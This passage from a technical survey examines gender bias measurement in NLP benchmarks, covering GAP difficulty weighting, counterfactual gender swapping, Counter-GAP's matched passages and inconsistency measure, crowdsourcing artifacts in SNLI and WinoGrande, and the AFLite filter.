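All four systems did worse on feminine pronouns in GAP, but ranking them by how close their masculine and feminine scores are gives opposite orders on GAP and OntoNotes. The end-to-end system is closest to equality on GAP and furthest from it on OntoNotes. The OntoNotes ratios are probably less reliable, because the feminine pairs come from only 104 groups of linked mentions, compared with 403 for the masculine pairs. If each group stands for one person, a few women who appear often could largely determine the feminine score.

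The GAP ratios have a different problem, which is that the feminine passages evidently name more people, besides the two the raters judged, whom a program could choose by mistake. Webster and colleagues tested a baseline program that ignores gender and picks one of the people named in the passage at random. It scored 43.6 on masculine passages and 39.3 on feminine ones, a ratio of 0.90. When they let it choose only between the two judged names, the ratio rose to 1.06. Under the same restriction, the ratios for two rules based on sentence structure rose from 0.89 and 0.94 to 1.00.

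### Equal counts and unequal difficulty

To find out how large this difference was, Kocijan, Camburu and Lukasiewicz (2021) hand-marked every personal name in the 2,000 passages of the GAP test set for *The Gap on GAP*. Masculine passages contained 5.55 names on average and feminine ones 6.30. The correct name was also further from the pronoun in feminine passages. If the name nearest the pronoun counts as 1 and the next nearest as 2, the correct name's average position was 1.86 in masculine passages and 2.32 in feminine ones.

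Kocijan and his co-authors replaced the F1 score with accuracy, meaning how often a system found the right name, because the F1 score penalizes equally wrong answers differently. In one passage, Kathleen first appears when Theresa and Myra visit "her" in prison. GAP lists Kathleen and Theresa as the two names to judge, so a system that wrongly answers Theresa gets an extra penalty, while one that wrongly answers Myra does not. They also left out the roughly 10% of passages in which neither listed name was right.

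By this measure, a program that picks a name at random has a feminine-to-masculine ratio of 0.85. It does worse on passages with more names, since it is right one time in five with five names and one time in six with six. A program that always picks the nearest name scores 0.78. One that always picks the third nearest scores 1.35 and looks strongly biased in favor of women, because the right name is more often third nearest in feminine passages than in masculine ones.

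A constructed example shows how the same thing can happen to a system that is often right. Suppose a model answers 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones correctly, whatever the gender of the pronoun. Of 100 masculine questions, 60 are easy, while of 100 feminine questions only 40 are. The model's accuracy is then

masculine: 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50% = 74%
feminine: 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 50% = 66%.

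The ratio is 0.89, about the same as for the systems that Webster and colleagues tested, although this model treats equally hard questions identically.

### Weighting the test questions

One way to balance a benchmark is to delete questions until the masculine and feminine ones have the same mix of properties. In GAP, balancing either the number of names or the distance between the pronoun and the correct name this way would leave 75% of the questions, and balancing both would leave less than 70%. Balancing further properties would remove even more. Kocijan and colleagues instead kept the questions and weighted them, so that some count for more than one question and others for less.

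Let A be the masculine questions, B the feminine ones, n the total number and wᵢ the weight of question i. Let S₁, S₂ and so on be sets of questions that share a property, such as having exactly five names, or having the right name second nearest to the pronoun. The weights must meet four conditions:

- Σ wᵢ over A ∩ Sⱼ = Σ wᵢ over B ∩ Sⱼ, for every set Sⱼ
- Σ wᵢ over A = Σ wᵢ over B
- Σ wᵢ over all questions = n
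- wᵢ ≥ 0

The first condition balances the questions by giving masculine ones with five names the same total weight as feminine ones with five names. The next two give each gender half of the total weight. The last rules out negative weights, which would reward wrong answers.

In the constructed example, one solution weights each easy masculine question by 50/60, or about 0.83, and each hard one by 50/40, or 1.25, and swaps these weights for the feminine questions. Easy and hard questions then count equally within each gender, and the model scores 70% on both genders.

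Many other weights would satisfy the conditions, and some of them are absurd. For example, one hard masculine question could have a weight of 50 and the other 39 a weight of zero, so that a quarter of the whole test depended on a single answer. To avoid this, Kocijan and colleagues chose the weights that minimize

Σ max(wᵢ, wⱼ) over all pairs in A + Σ max(wᵢ, wⱼ) over all pairs in B.

The formula takes this form because nobody knows in advance which questions a model will get right. In the worst case, the model gets right exactly the questions with the largest weights, or exactly those with the smallest, and the weights distort the score most. The sum limits this worst case because the largest weight in a group counts in every pair that it belongs to, the next largest in all but one of its pairs, and so on. For the masculine questions in the example, the sum is 5,450 with the sensible weights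 and 8,375 with the absurd ones. The conditions and the sum can all be written as linear expressions, so a standard linear optimization program finds the best weights.

With these weights, the programs that pick a random, nearest or second-nearest name all reached a ratio of 1.00, and the one that picks the third-nearest reached 1.01. These results were expected because the programs depend only on the two properties that the weights balance, so they confirm the calculation but not the usefulness of the method. Balancing only one property at a time was a more informative check. The random picker moved from 0.85 to 0.90 with only the distance balanced, and the nearest-name picker moved from 0.78 to 0.80 with only the number of names balanced, so correcting one imbalance did not worsen the other.

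The weights average 1, but nine passages, all masculine, had weights between 4.8 and 9.7. Few masculine passages have a very long list of names or a very distant right answer, so each one that does needs a large weight to balance the many feminine passages like it. Kocijan and colleagues therefore made a second version without the passages that have more than 15 names or have the right name in fifth place or beyond. It keeps 1,670 of the 2,000 passages, and its ten largest weights average 3.3, down from 6.3. The researchers recommend it over the full version.

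### What weighting changed for real systems

Kocijan and colleagues recalculated the ratios for 16 published models, seven of which appear in the table. SpanBERT is a variant of BERT trained to predict whole phrases rather than single words.

| Model | Plain accuracy ratio | Weighted | Weighted, trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| BERT trained on GAP | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
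| BERT-large coreference system | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| SpanBERT-large coreference system | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| End-to-end neural, later version | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| The same with adversarial training | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Referential Reader | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

On the full set, the weighted ratio of each of the 16 models is within 0.03 of its plain ratio. On the trimmed set, the ratio remained below 1 for twelve models, was 1 for one and was above 1 for three. The extra names in feminine passages, which badly misled a random picker, therefore explain little of the gap in systems that read the sentence. The ratios of stronger models changed least, probably because extra names mislead them less. The ratios of older recurrent networks, which process text word by word, changed more than those of models such as BERT.

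Training on GAP mattered more than weighting. It raised BERT's trimmed ratio from 0.87 to 0.97, a difference that would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. The improvement may not carry over to other text, since Zhang and colleagues note that some studies found that models trained on GAP generalize poorly to other datasets.

The method treats the number of names and the distance to the right one as nuisances. That is reasonable for testing whether a model treats "she" and "he" differently in equally hard passages, but less reasonable for measuring how well the model works on Wikipedia's articles about women. If those articles really do mention more people, a model that does worse on passages with many names serves their readers worse, and weighting removes this effect from the plain ratio.

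Weighting also corrects only imbalances that people have already identified. In GAP, people first had to notice that random guessing did worse on feminine passages, and then mark thousands of names. Kocijan and colleagues accept this limit and deliberately leave other differences uncorrected because some may be signs of bias. Their example is a model whose vocabulary comes mainly from text about men. Feminine passages would then contain more words unknown to the model, and weighting to remove this difference would hide a real fault.

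Human scores can help reveal differences in difficulty that nobody has listed. *Correct-Detect* (2025) compared people and language models on a mixture of ambiguous and unambiguous sentences, split almost evenly between the genders. People were right on 49.1% of the feminine sentences and 52.9% of the masculine ones, which the paper describes as very similar. The models were significantly worse on the feminine sentences. The human scores suggest that the two halves were about equally hard, although a gap of almost four points is not negligible when the gaps in models are often no larger.

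More recent language models perform almost equally well on masculine and feminine pronouns in GAP. *DR.GAP* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a gender-difference score, where zero means no difference, of 0.6 for GPT-4o, between 1.3 and 1.9 for QwQ-32B, Llama3-8B and Qwen3-30B, 2.5 for GPT-3.5, and 5.5 for Llama2-Alpaca, an older and smaller model. The paper does not define the score, which is probably the masculine score minus the feminine one in points. All six models are well behind the best ones of late 2026. A score near zero on GAP is weak evidence that a model avoids stereotypes, since GPT-4o had an accuracy gap of 40 on WinoBias in the same experiments.

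### Swapping the genders in training text

Copying every passage with the genders reversed would make the masculine and feminine halves equally hard without any list of properties. Kocijan and colleagues decided against this for GAP because its passages describe real people. A reversed copy may say that a man gave birth or change a historical figure's gender. A model that learned the facts from Wikipedia might then fail because the sentence contradicts them, and the failure would look like gender bias.

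Reversal is more common in training data, where a few false sentences matter less. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, call it counterfactual data augmentation. If c is an operation that reverses the gender words in a text x, and y is the correct answer, the new training set is

D ∪ {(c(x), y) for every (x, y) in D}.

The answer y stays the same, so the model repeatedly receives pairs of texts that differ only in gender and have the same solution. Antecedent switching instead changes the answer while keeping the gender the same.

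Lu and colleagues measured the difference between how strongly a coreference model linked an occupation to "he" and to "she", then averaged the size of this difference over many occupations. Training on the enlarged set reduced the average from 3.00 to 1.03 and barely changed the F1 score on ordinary coreference data, which was 67.4 compared with 67.2. Their dictionary replaces "king" with "queen" and "actor" with "actress", and a grammatical tagger decides whether "her" should become "him" or "his".

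Swapping gender words is harder when they refer to a named person. Changing "she" to "he" in a text about Queen Elizabeth produces nonsense, so Lu and colleagues left such words unchanged. Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) point out in *It's All in the Name* that this can strengthen the association that the method should weaken. If a text says that Tom is a powerful executive and calls him "he", the copy keeps "he", so the enlarged training set contains the link between "he" and "executive" twice.

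Zhao and colleagues solved the problem by replacing names with placeholders, so "John went to his house" becomes "E1 went to her house" in their swapped copies. Using placeholders and swapped copies together reduced the end-to-end system's gap on the harder WinoBias sentences from 26.6 to 5.9 F1 points. When they also swapped genders in the OntoNotes development set, the end-to-end system's score fell only from 66.4 to 65.9 and an older system's from 61.3 to 60.3. Errors in the swapping may explain part of these drops. Zhao and colleagues conclude that systems often do not rely on gender when a text offers enough other clues.

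Placeholders have a drawback that *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023) describes: real text contains real names, so a model can still rely on the gender associations of names once it is in use. Hall Maudslay and colleagues instead paired men's names with women's names and swapped them like any other gender words. They used the US record of names given to newborns and matched the 2,500 most common names of each gender on two properties:

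- **How common the name is.** If James, a very common name, always became the rare name Sybil, then Sybil would appear almost only in sentences originally about men, and would simply become a new masculine signal.
- **How strongly it belongs to one gender.** If the more neutral Taylor became John, a passage about a man called Taylor would still be about a man after the swap.

They also replaced duplication with substitution. They reversed the genders in each document with a probability of 50%, and put only one version in the training set. This avoids the odd statistics of duplicated text, such as almost every word occurring an even number of times.

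Hall Maudslay and colleagues tested this on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a model. They took the 1,000 words with the strongest gender associations and measured how clearly these still separated into masculine and feminine clusters after treatment. With name pairs and substitution, this measure fell by 58% on a news corpus and by 39% on Wikipedia. But much of the association remained, and on Wikipedia a classifier could still identify the original gender association of 88.9% of strongly gendered words.

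Swapping also makes some sentences false or odd, and no dictionary can prevent this entirely. Words such as "breastfeed" and "uterus" have no counterpart. The pair "manager" and "manageress", which Lu and colleagues used, treats "manager" as a man's title although it now applies to anyone. Every list of word pairs also assumes two genders. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022) checked 500 sentences produced by simple swapping and found 22 incorrect ones (4.4%). Most had a man's name with "she", as in a sentence about the baseball pitcher Onelki Garcia. Such mismatches are especially harmful in coreference training because they suggest that the pronoun refers to somebody else.

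Even when gendered words are swapped correctly, the resulting sentences can differ from natural text. Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, attribute the loss of language ability that often follows training on swapped sentences to the difference between those sentences and the model's original training text. They have a larger model, Llama-3-8B, rewrite each swapped sentence with more context. They then measure how uncertain the smaller model is about the meaning of each rewritten sentence and discard those with the highest uncertainty, for example the top 30%. In tests on five models, the largest with about a billion parameters, they report less bias than with ordinary swapping and no loss of language ability. However, the rewriting model may have gender stereotypes of its own and could bring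 them back into the text.

### Counter-GAP: matched passages from fiction

False facts are less of a problem if the people in a passage never existed. Xie, Kocijan and colleagues (2023), in *Counter-GAP*, used GAP's three arrangements to search 1,575 works of fiction for passages of up to five sentences with exactly two men's names and two women's names. They turned each passage into a quadruple, a group of four versions. An invented example shows the pattern:

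| Version | Text | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Tom lent Herbert money in front of Julia and Maria, and he promised to repay it. | Herbert |
| Names switched within each gender | Herbert lent Tom money in front of Maria and Julia, and he promised to repay it. | Tom |
| Genders reversed | Julia lent Maria money in front of Tom and Herbert, and she promised to repay it. | Maria |
| Genders reversed, names switched | Maria lent Julia money in front of Herbert and Tom, and she promised to repay it. | Julia |

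The borrower is the correct answer in all four versions. Each version has the same number of names and the same distance from the pronoun to the correct name, so the masculine and feminine questions match on these properties. Unlike weighting, swapping also matches them on any other property it leaves unchanged, including ones nobody has thought of.

Xie and colleagues took several precautions against invalid swaps. Three crowd workers labeled every version and reported anything that contradicted common sense, such as a man giving birth. The researchers discarded a quadruple unless all four versions had the same majority answer. They also removed passages about real people and balanced the number of originally masculine and originally feminine passages. These steps left 1,002 of the 2,585 quadruples. The researchers also compared the models' accuracy on the original and the reversed genders.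 It never differed by more than 0.6 points, so the artificial versions do not seem to be harder.

The filtering probably removed the passages in which gender most affects how people read. If readers interpret a pronoun differently when the people in a scene are women, the four answers disagree and the filter discards the quadruple. Roughly half the passages come from old novels and may reflect older ideas about men and women.

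### Bias cancellation and the inconsistency measure

Matched versions allow each quadruple to be examined separately, which matters because an average can hide bias. Suppose a model is right on both masculine versions of one quadruple and wrong on both feminine ones, and does the reverse on another quadruple. Its accuracy is 50% for each gender, so the difference is zero, even though gender decided every answer. Xie and colleagues call this bias cancellation.

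Their alternative counts how often a model is right on one version and wrong on another. Let f(x) be 1 if the model answers version x correctly and 0 if not. Call the masculine versions m₁ and m₂ and the feminine ones w₁ and w₂. For one quadruple,

I_within = ( |f(m₁) − f(m₂)| + |f(w₁) − f(w₂)| ) / 2
I_across = ( |f(m₁) − f(w₁)| + |f(m₁) − f(w₂)| + |f(m₂) − f(w₁)| + |f(m₂) − f(w₂)| ) / 4.

The researchers average I_across and I_within over all quadruples and report the difference, ΔI = I_across − I_within. The subtraction is necessary because changing the names alone may change a model's answer. A model that guesses at random is, on average, equally inconsistent within and across genders, so its ΔI is about zero. In the example of bias cancellation, I_within is 0 and I_across is 1, so ΔI is 1, its highest possible value.

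Xie and colleagues trained four models on OntoNotes and tested them on Counter-GAP. An asterisk marks a result that is statistically significant at the 1% level.

| Model | Masculine accuracy | Feminine accuracy | Difference (points) | I_within | I_across | ΔI (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 63.1% | 59.5% | +3.6* | 16.0% | 20.8% | +4.8* |
| BERT-large | 72.6% | 72.1% | +0.5 | 10.3% | 12.6% | +2.3* |
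| SpanBERT-base | 71.4% | 69.1% | +2.3* | 11.1% | 13.6% | +2.5* |
| SpanBERT-large | 77.3% | 75.4% | +1.85* | 6.0% | 7.5% | +1.5* |

BERT-large is the clearest case of cancellation. Its accuracy is almost the same for both genders, yet its answers switch between right and wrong more often when the gender changes than when only the names do. The effect is moderate, and SpanBERT-large shows no sign of it, since its ΔI is smaller than its accuracy difference. In all four models, most of the inconsistency comes from changing the names and remains when the gender stays the same.

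The researchers also measured SpanBERT-large's accuracy difference on three sets of passages:

| Test set | Masculine accuracy | Feminine accuracy | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAP (Wikipedia) | 85.1% | 79.8% | +5.3 |
| Original passages of Counter-GAP (fiction, unmatched) | 75.3% | 78.4% | −3.2 |
| All of Counter-GAP (fiction, matched) | 77.3% | 75.4% | +1.85 |

The same model seems to favor men on Wikipedia and women in fiction, and the matched passages show a small advantage for men. Xie and colleagues conclude that unmatched passages can't measure bias reliably. The comparison between the two fiction sets supports this best, because both come from the same books. The reversal is less certain because the unmatched set has only about 500 passages of each gender, so a three-point difference could easily be chance.

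Weighting for names and distance barely changed SpanBERT-large's ratio, so if GAP's gap of 5.3 points came mostly from differences in difficulty, the cause would have to be some other property of the passages. The model may instead do worse on women in Wikipedia than in novels. Only matched passages from Wikipedia could settle this, but swapping the genders in those passages would make many of them false.

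### Testing name pairs on matched passages

Xie and colleagues used Counter-GAP to compare two ways of enlarging the OntoNotes training set, placeholders and name pairs. All figures in the table are in percentage points.

| Model | ΔI, no treatment | ΔI, placeholders | ΔI, name pairs | Accuracy difference, no treatment | Accuracy difference, placeholders | Accuracy difference, name pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
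| BERT-base | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.85 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| BERT-large | 2.3 | 1.75 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.95 |
| SpanBERT-base | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 2.3 | 5.1 | 0.95 |
| SpanBERT-large | 1.5 | 1.45 | 0.15 | 1.85 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

Name pairs gave the lowest ΔI for all four models, and the remaining bias was no longer statistically significant for three of them. Placeholders such as "E1" and "E2" helped BERT-base but hardly changed ΔI for either SpanBERT model, and they increased the accuracy difference for BERT-large and SpanBERT-base. One likely reason is that Counter-GAP uses only real names, and training on placeholders does not teach a model to treat names like Tom and Julia alike.

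Name pairs also raised every model's accuracy on Counter-GAP by 0.8 to 5.5 points, but lowered the F1 score on OntoNotes by up to 0.8 points. Xie and colleagues therefore think the method suits tasks that consist mainly of personal names. It needs a list that classifies each name as either masculine or feminine, which excludes people whose names or pronouns fit neither category. It would also fail for Chinese, where names do not in principle indicate gender.

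## What crowd workers bring to the sentences they write

KnowRef, GAP and Counter-GAP reuse sentences that people wrote for other purposes. Researchers who need sentences of a special kind, such as twins, often pay crowd workers to write them. The workers usually earn a fixed sum per item, so once they find a pattern that meets the rules, they earn more by repeating it with new names than by thinking of another. People working fast also tend to write whatever comes to mind first. Many people asked to write about a nurse and a surgeon will make the nurse a woman and the surgeon a man. If hundreds of workers make the same choice, the dataset contains a stereotype that nobody intended.

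Much of the evidence comes from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), released in 2015 with 570,000 sentence pairs. It tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, not how it handles pronouns. Workers read the caption of a photo, without seeing the photo, and wrote three new captions: one that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. A model then has to predict which of the three labels fits each pair.

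### Stereotypes in invented captions

To write something that might be true, a worker has to add a detail that the caption does not contain. Given "A woman is standing at a bus stop", the worker might invent a job for her or a place she is going. Rudinger, May and Van Durme (2017), in *Social Bias in Elicited Natural Language Inferences*, looked for stereotypes in these additions and distinguished them from stereotypes already in the captions. To focus on what the workers added, they calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between words in the captions and words in the workers' sentences, ignoring pairs that occurred together fewer than five times. The table gives some of the words with the strongest associations.

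| Word in the original caption | Workers' words, all three labels | Workers' words, "might be true" only |
|---|---|---|
| women | actresses, husbands, gossip | gossip, husbands, bridesmaids, strippers, purses |
| men | supervisors, contractors | lumberjacks, supervisors, thieves, contractors, engineers |

The stereotypes looked strongest in the "might be true" sentences. Rudinger and her co-authors suggest that this label leaves workers the most freedom, and so may encourage them to fall back on stereotypes. Some workers wrote openly offensive sentences. For a caption about an African American man looking at butchered meat, one worker's "definitely false" sentence was that a black man is in jail.

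The lists show which associations are strong but not how common they are. PMI can be very high for rare words, so a word that workers used with "women" only five times can rank near the top. Some of the associations could also be due to chance. The link between "women" and "gossip" was statistically significant, but the one between "men" and "supervisors" was not. The method also doesn't fully separate the workers' own associations from the influence of the captions. If the photos showed many women in hair salons, workers would have good reason to write "hairdresser". Rudinger and colleagues acknowledge that the two sources are not independent.

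### Words that give away the label

Workers' writing habits can also reveal the correct label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the workers' sentences without the captions. Nobody can tell whether "The man is asleep" is true of a photo without knowing what the photo shows, so the classifier should have done no better than always choosing the most common label, which is right 34% of the time. It was right on 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI, a later set that uses letters, fiction and other kinds of text instead of captions.

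The classifier succeeded because workers had found quick ways to write each kind of sentence:

- **Definitely false.** They used words such as "nobody" and "no", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity.
- **Might be true.** They added a purpose, or an adjective such as "tall" or "sad".
- **Definitely true.** They made the caption vaguer, turning a dog into an animal and a beach into "outdoors".

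Workers often removed gender when they made a caption vaguer. One caption mentions two men and a woman who is selling bamboo sticks, and for the true sentence the worker wrote only that there are at least three people on a loading dock. A word such as "person" therefore became a hint that the sentence was true.

The instructions probably caused some of these habits. Their example paired two dogs running through a field with the true sentence "There are animals outdoors," and both "animal" and "outdoors" became words that gave away the label. A later experiment supports this explanation. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave nearly the same instructions to three language models. The instructions' example of a sentence that might be true contained "someone," and Llama 2 used that word more than 4,000 times, almost always for that label.

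A stronger classifier that read only the new sentences correctly labeled 86% to 96% of the data written by language models, compared with 72% of SNLI. Low pay and haste therefore can't fully explain why labels can be predicted from the new sentences, since neither affects a language model. The models also linked women with baking and shopping, and men with football and fighting. But they had learned from human text, so the experiment does not show that the writing task alone produces stereotypes.

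Expert writers seem to leave fewer such clues. *IndoNLI* (2021), a similar dataset in Indonesian, has one part written by experts and one by non-experts. The three words most typical of false sentences were all negations in the non-experts' part, compared with only one of the three in the experts' part. For SNLI, *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) again lists "nobody", "no" and "never" among the clearest signs of a false sentence.

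Gururangan and colleagues warned that such clues are hard to remove afterwards. If researchers delete every false sentence that contains "no", the word becomes a clue that a sentence is one of the other two kinds. They suggested changing the instructions so that workers use a wider range of strategies.

### A few people write most of the sentences

Crowdsourced datasets often depend on a few very productive writers. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, tested whether models learn the habits of individual writers. They used MultiNLI and two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA on science and CommonsenseQA on everyday knowledge. They trained BERT with and without a code identifying the writer of each example. They also tested it on examples by groups of five people who had written none of the training data, and compared the results with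 those from a random split of the data.

| Dataset | Questions | Writers | Accuracy without writer's code | Accuracy with writer's code | Change on new writers, five groups (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 52.2% | 56.4% | −12.4 to −23.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 53.6% | 55.3% | −9.5 to +6.5 |
| MultiNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 82.9% | 84.5% | −4.6 to +2.5 |

Giving the model the writer's identity raised accuracy on all three datasets, although the gain on CommonsenseQA could be chance. Testing on writers absent from the training data lowered accuracy sharply on OpenBookQA, but the results for CommonsenseQA and MultiNLI were mixed. To check whether the new writers' examples were harder, Geva and colleagues also took the five most productive writers one at a time and moved a small share of each one's examples into the training data. Accuracy on that writer's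 remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points for OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, which suggests that the examples had been unfamiliar rather than hard. It hardly changed for MultiNLI, which has far more examples and spreads them more evenly among its writers.

Geva and colleagues did not study gender, but one person's stereotypes could spread the same way as other habits. A single worker wrote 24% of OpenBookQA. If that worker had always made the scientist a man, almost a quarter of the questions would have followed the pattern. A test set by the same writers would follow it too, so it would not reveal the problem.

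Recent studies of gender-related data mostly examine people who label text, for example as sexist or not, and find large differences between individuals. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) covers 348 people who each labeled about 57 English tweets. The strictest called 93.0% of their tweets sexist and the most lenient 10.5%. This range is partly due to different groups labeling different tweets. In *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of Arabic comments with three annotators for each dialect, the shares within one dialect still ranged from 33.2% to 55.3%.

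The annotators' own gender seems to explain little of this. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) found no significant difference between men's and women's labels for sexist tweets. The majority of men and the majority of women agreed 74% of the time, although that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often two mixed-gender groups would agree. Ethnicity mattered more. The odds that a Black annotator would call a tweet sexist were 5.5 times those for a White annotator. The tweet's content mattered more than any annotator characteristic. According to *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, the effect of such characteristics depends on the task, so these results may not apply to people who write sentences. But they suggest that hiring equal numbers of men and women would not be enough to balance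 a dataset.

### How workers wrote WinoGrande

Sakaguchi and colleagues expected the workers who wrote WinoGrande to repeat themselves, because inventing twins from nothing is hard. They therefore gave the workers a random starting point and strict rules, on the theory that suitable constraints help people to be creative. The process had four steps:

1. A worker picked a random word from a random article on WikiHow, a website of practical guides. Both twins had to contain this anchor word, which could not be a word like "the" or "of".
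2. The worker wrote two sentences of 15 to 30 words that shared at least 70% of their words but had different answers. They could describe two people of the same gender with contrasting traits, emotions or social roles, or two objects with contrasting properties or uses.
3. The worker received $0.40 for the pair. Only people with at least 5,000 approved tasks and a 99% approval rate could take part.
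4. Three other workers checked each sentence for $0.03. Sakaguchi and colleagues kept it if most of them chose the right answer, they agreed that one answer was clearly more plausible, and the words around the pronoun did not give the answer away.

In one of the resulting pairs, Robert wakes up at nine and Samuel at six, and "he" has either "less" or "more" time to get ready for school.

The workers wrote about 77,000 sentences, and 68% of them (about 53,000) passed the check. At these rates, the writing cost about $15,000 and the checking about $7,000, before any fees. The pay gave workers a strong reason to hurry. At Davis's speed of three schemas an hour, a WinoGrande worker would have earned $1.20 an hour.

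Sakaguchi and colleagues report that the anchor words greatly increased the variety of topics in a pilot study, but they give no figures. The check by three workers missed some faulty sentences. In *WinoWhat*, Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) rejected 82 of the 1,267 validation sentences (6%) for faults such as bad grammar or an answer that can be guessed from word association. In *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset*, Ojastu, Kuulmets and colleagues (2025) found that 89 of the 1,767 test sentences (5%) were ambiguous or had the wrong answer.

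People also disagree about which sentences are ambiguous. After Ojastu and colleagues had translated and corrected the test set, two of them labeled every sentence independently. One found 22 sentences impossible to decide and the other found 106, but only eight sentences were on both lists. So whether a sentence passes a check by three people depends partly on which three people check it.

### What each rule controls

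The rules deal mainly with clues to the answer. None of them addresses how often men and women appear.

| Rule | Agreement cues and other artifacts | Imbalance | Stereotypes | Performance gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random anchor word | Reduces repeated topics | Not addressed | May reduce them slightly | Not addressed |
| At least 70% shared words | Clues in the shared words cancel out | Not addressed | Cancel out only as clues to the answer | Not addressed |
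| Two people of the same gender | Removes gender agreement cues | Not addressed | The candidates' genders can't point to the answer, but roles are free | Not addressed |
| Check by three workers | Removes obvious word association | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |

The overlap rule is looser than the one for Winograd schemas, where a single word or phrase changes. Up to six words can differ in a 20-word sentence, which leaves more room for a clue that points to the right answer in both twins. The cancellation also works only while both twins are in the dataset, and later filtering with AFLite often removed just one.

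WinoGrande's published problems have a blank in place of the pronoun, and the model chooses which name or noun belongs there. Gender can still reveal the answer if another word refers to the missing name, as in "Anna lent Peter a coat because _ had left his at home." The rules for crowd workers prevent this by requiring two people of the same gender, but they don't require two objects to match in grammatical number. In one problem, a girl eats fewer beans than meat because "_ made her full". In English, "made" fits both beans and meat, but a machine translation into Estonian used a verb form that fits only the singular "meat", so the grammar revealed the answer.

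Majority voting removes individual mistakes but not assumptions the workers share. If all three workers find it natural that two women are baking and two men are climbing, they have no reason to object, and the questions they answer aren't about gender.

An invented set of 100 problems shows how stereotypes can pass every rule. Suppose 40 problems are about cooking, 30 with two women and 10 with two men, and 60 are about sport, 15 with two women and 45 with two men. The candidates always have the same gender, so gender never reveals the answer. But women appear in 45 of the 100 problems, so the PMI between women and cooking is

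ln [ 0.30 / (0.45 × 0.40) ] ≈ 0.51,

while for men it is ln [ 0.10 / (0.55 × 0.40) ] ≈ −0.79. A model trained on these problems could learn that cooking goes with women, even though this never helps it to answer one of them.

### How many of the people are men

No published study seems to have counted the pairs of men and pairs of women in WinoGrande, or the traits and jobs that the workers gave them. The closest is *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks* (Kraft, Simon and Schimmler, 2025), which analyzed the content of 20 benchmarks. A program matched names in the questions to entries in Wikidata, a public database, and looked up each person's gender and occupation. It found 477 entries with a gender for WinoGrande. The ratio of men to women, which the paper shows only in a chart, was among the most even of all the benchmarks.

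This is some evidence against a large imbalance, but it is indirect, since the study counted people rather than pairs and the program probably missed many names. The finding about occupations is much weaker. The most common jobs included several in sport for the men and leaned toward entertainment for the women. But WinoGrande's sentences are mostly about invented people with only a first name. If the program matches "Robert" to a famous athlete, the database supplies a job that the sentence never mentions. The result may therefore reflect which Roberts and Samanthas are famous, and it is little evidence of the roles that workers gave to men and women.

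Question writers for other benchmarks also often default to men. In CommonsenseQA, which crowd workers wrote, Kraft and colleagues found 179 questions with "he", "man" or "his" and only 49 with "she", "woman", "her" or "hers". The true difference may be slightly larger, since the list for men left out "him". In many of these questions, gender made no difference to the answer. The paper introducing GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, notes that the benchmark's highly educated question writers also tended to use masculine pronouns for scientists.

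WinoGrande may be more even because its workers had to think of two people of the same gender for each social problem, but this is a guess. None of the 30 benchmark papers that Kraft and colleagues read, including WinoGrande's, reported the gender of its writers or annotators, so readers can't tell from the papers whether men and women wrote about different people.

Counting the pairs in WinoGrande by gender would be fairly simple, because a list of first names like the one behind KnowRef would identify most of them. The count would apply to only part of the dataset. Gevers and colleagues sorted the validation sentences by the kind of knowledge they require, and the two largest groups were physical and social knowledge. Many of the physical problems ask about two objects, which have no gender. Recording traits and roles would take more work, since someone would have to read the sentences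 and note who is strong, who is careless and who looks after the children.

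## Removing predictable examples with AFLite

The workers who checked WinoGrande's sentences read them one at a time, so they could notice a clue within a sentence but not a pattern across thousands of them. Sakaguchi and colleagues therefore wrote a program to find such patterns, called AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering. It is "adversarial" because it uses a language model to make a test harder for language models. AFLite filters questions only by how predictable their answers are, so nobody has to list the artifacts in advance. This is an advantage with gender stereotypes, since no list of them could be complete, but AFLite leaves in any stereotype that does not help predict the answer.

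### How the filter works

The researchers filtered the roughly 53,000 questions that had passed the workers' check as follows:

1. They used 6,000 questions to tune RoBERTa for the task and then discarded those questions.
2. The tuned RoBERTa turned each of the remaining 47,000 questions into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the question.
3. They trained 64 linear classifiers, which simply add up the numbers in an embedding with different weights. Each classifier trained on 10,000 random questions and then predicted, for all the others, whether the first or the second option was right.
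4. They gave each question a predictability score.
5. They removed the 500 questions with the highest scores, as long as those scores were at least 0.75.
6. They repeated steps 3 to 5 on the remaining questions until fewer than 500 scored 0.75 or more.

The score of a question e is

score(e) = correct predictions for e / all predictions for e,

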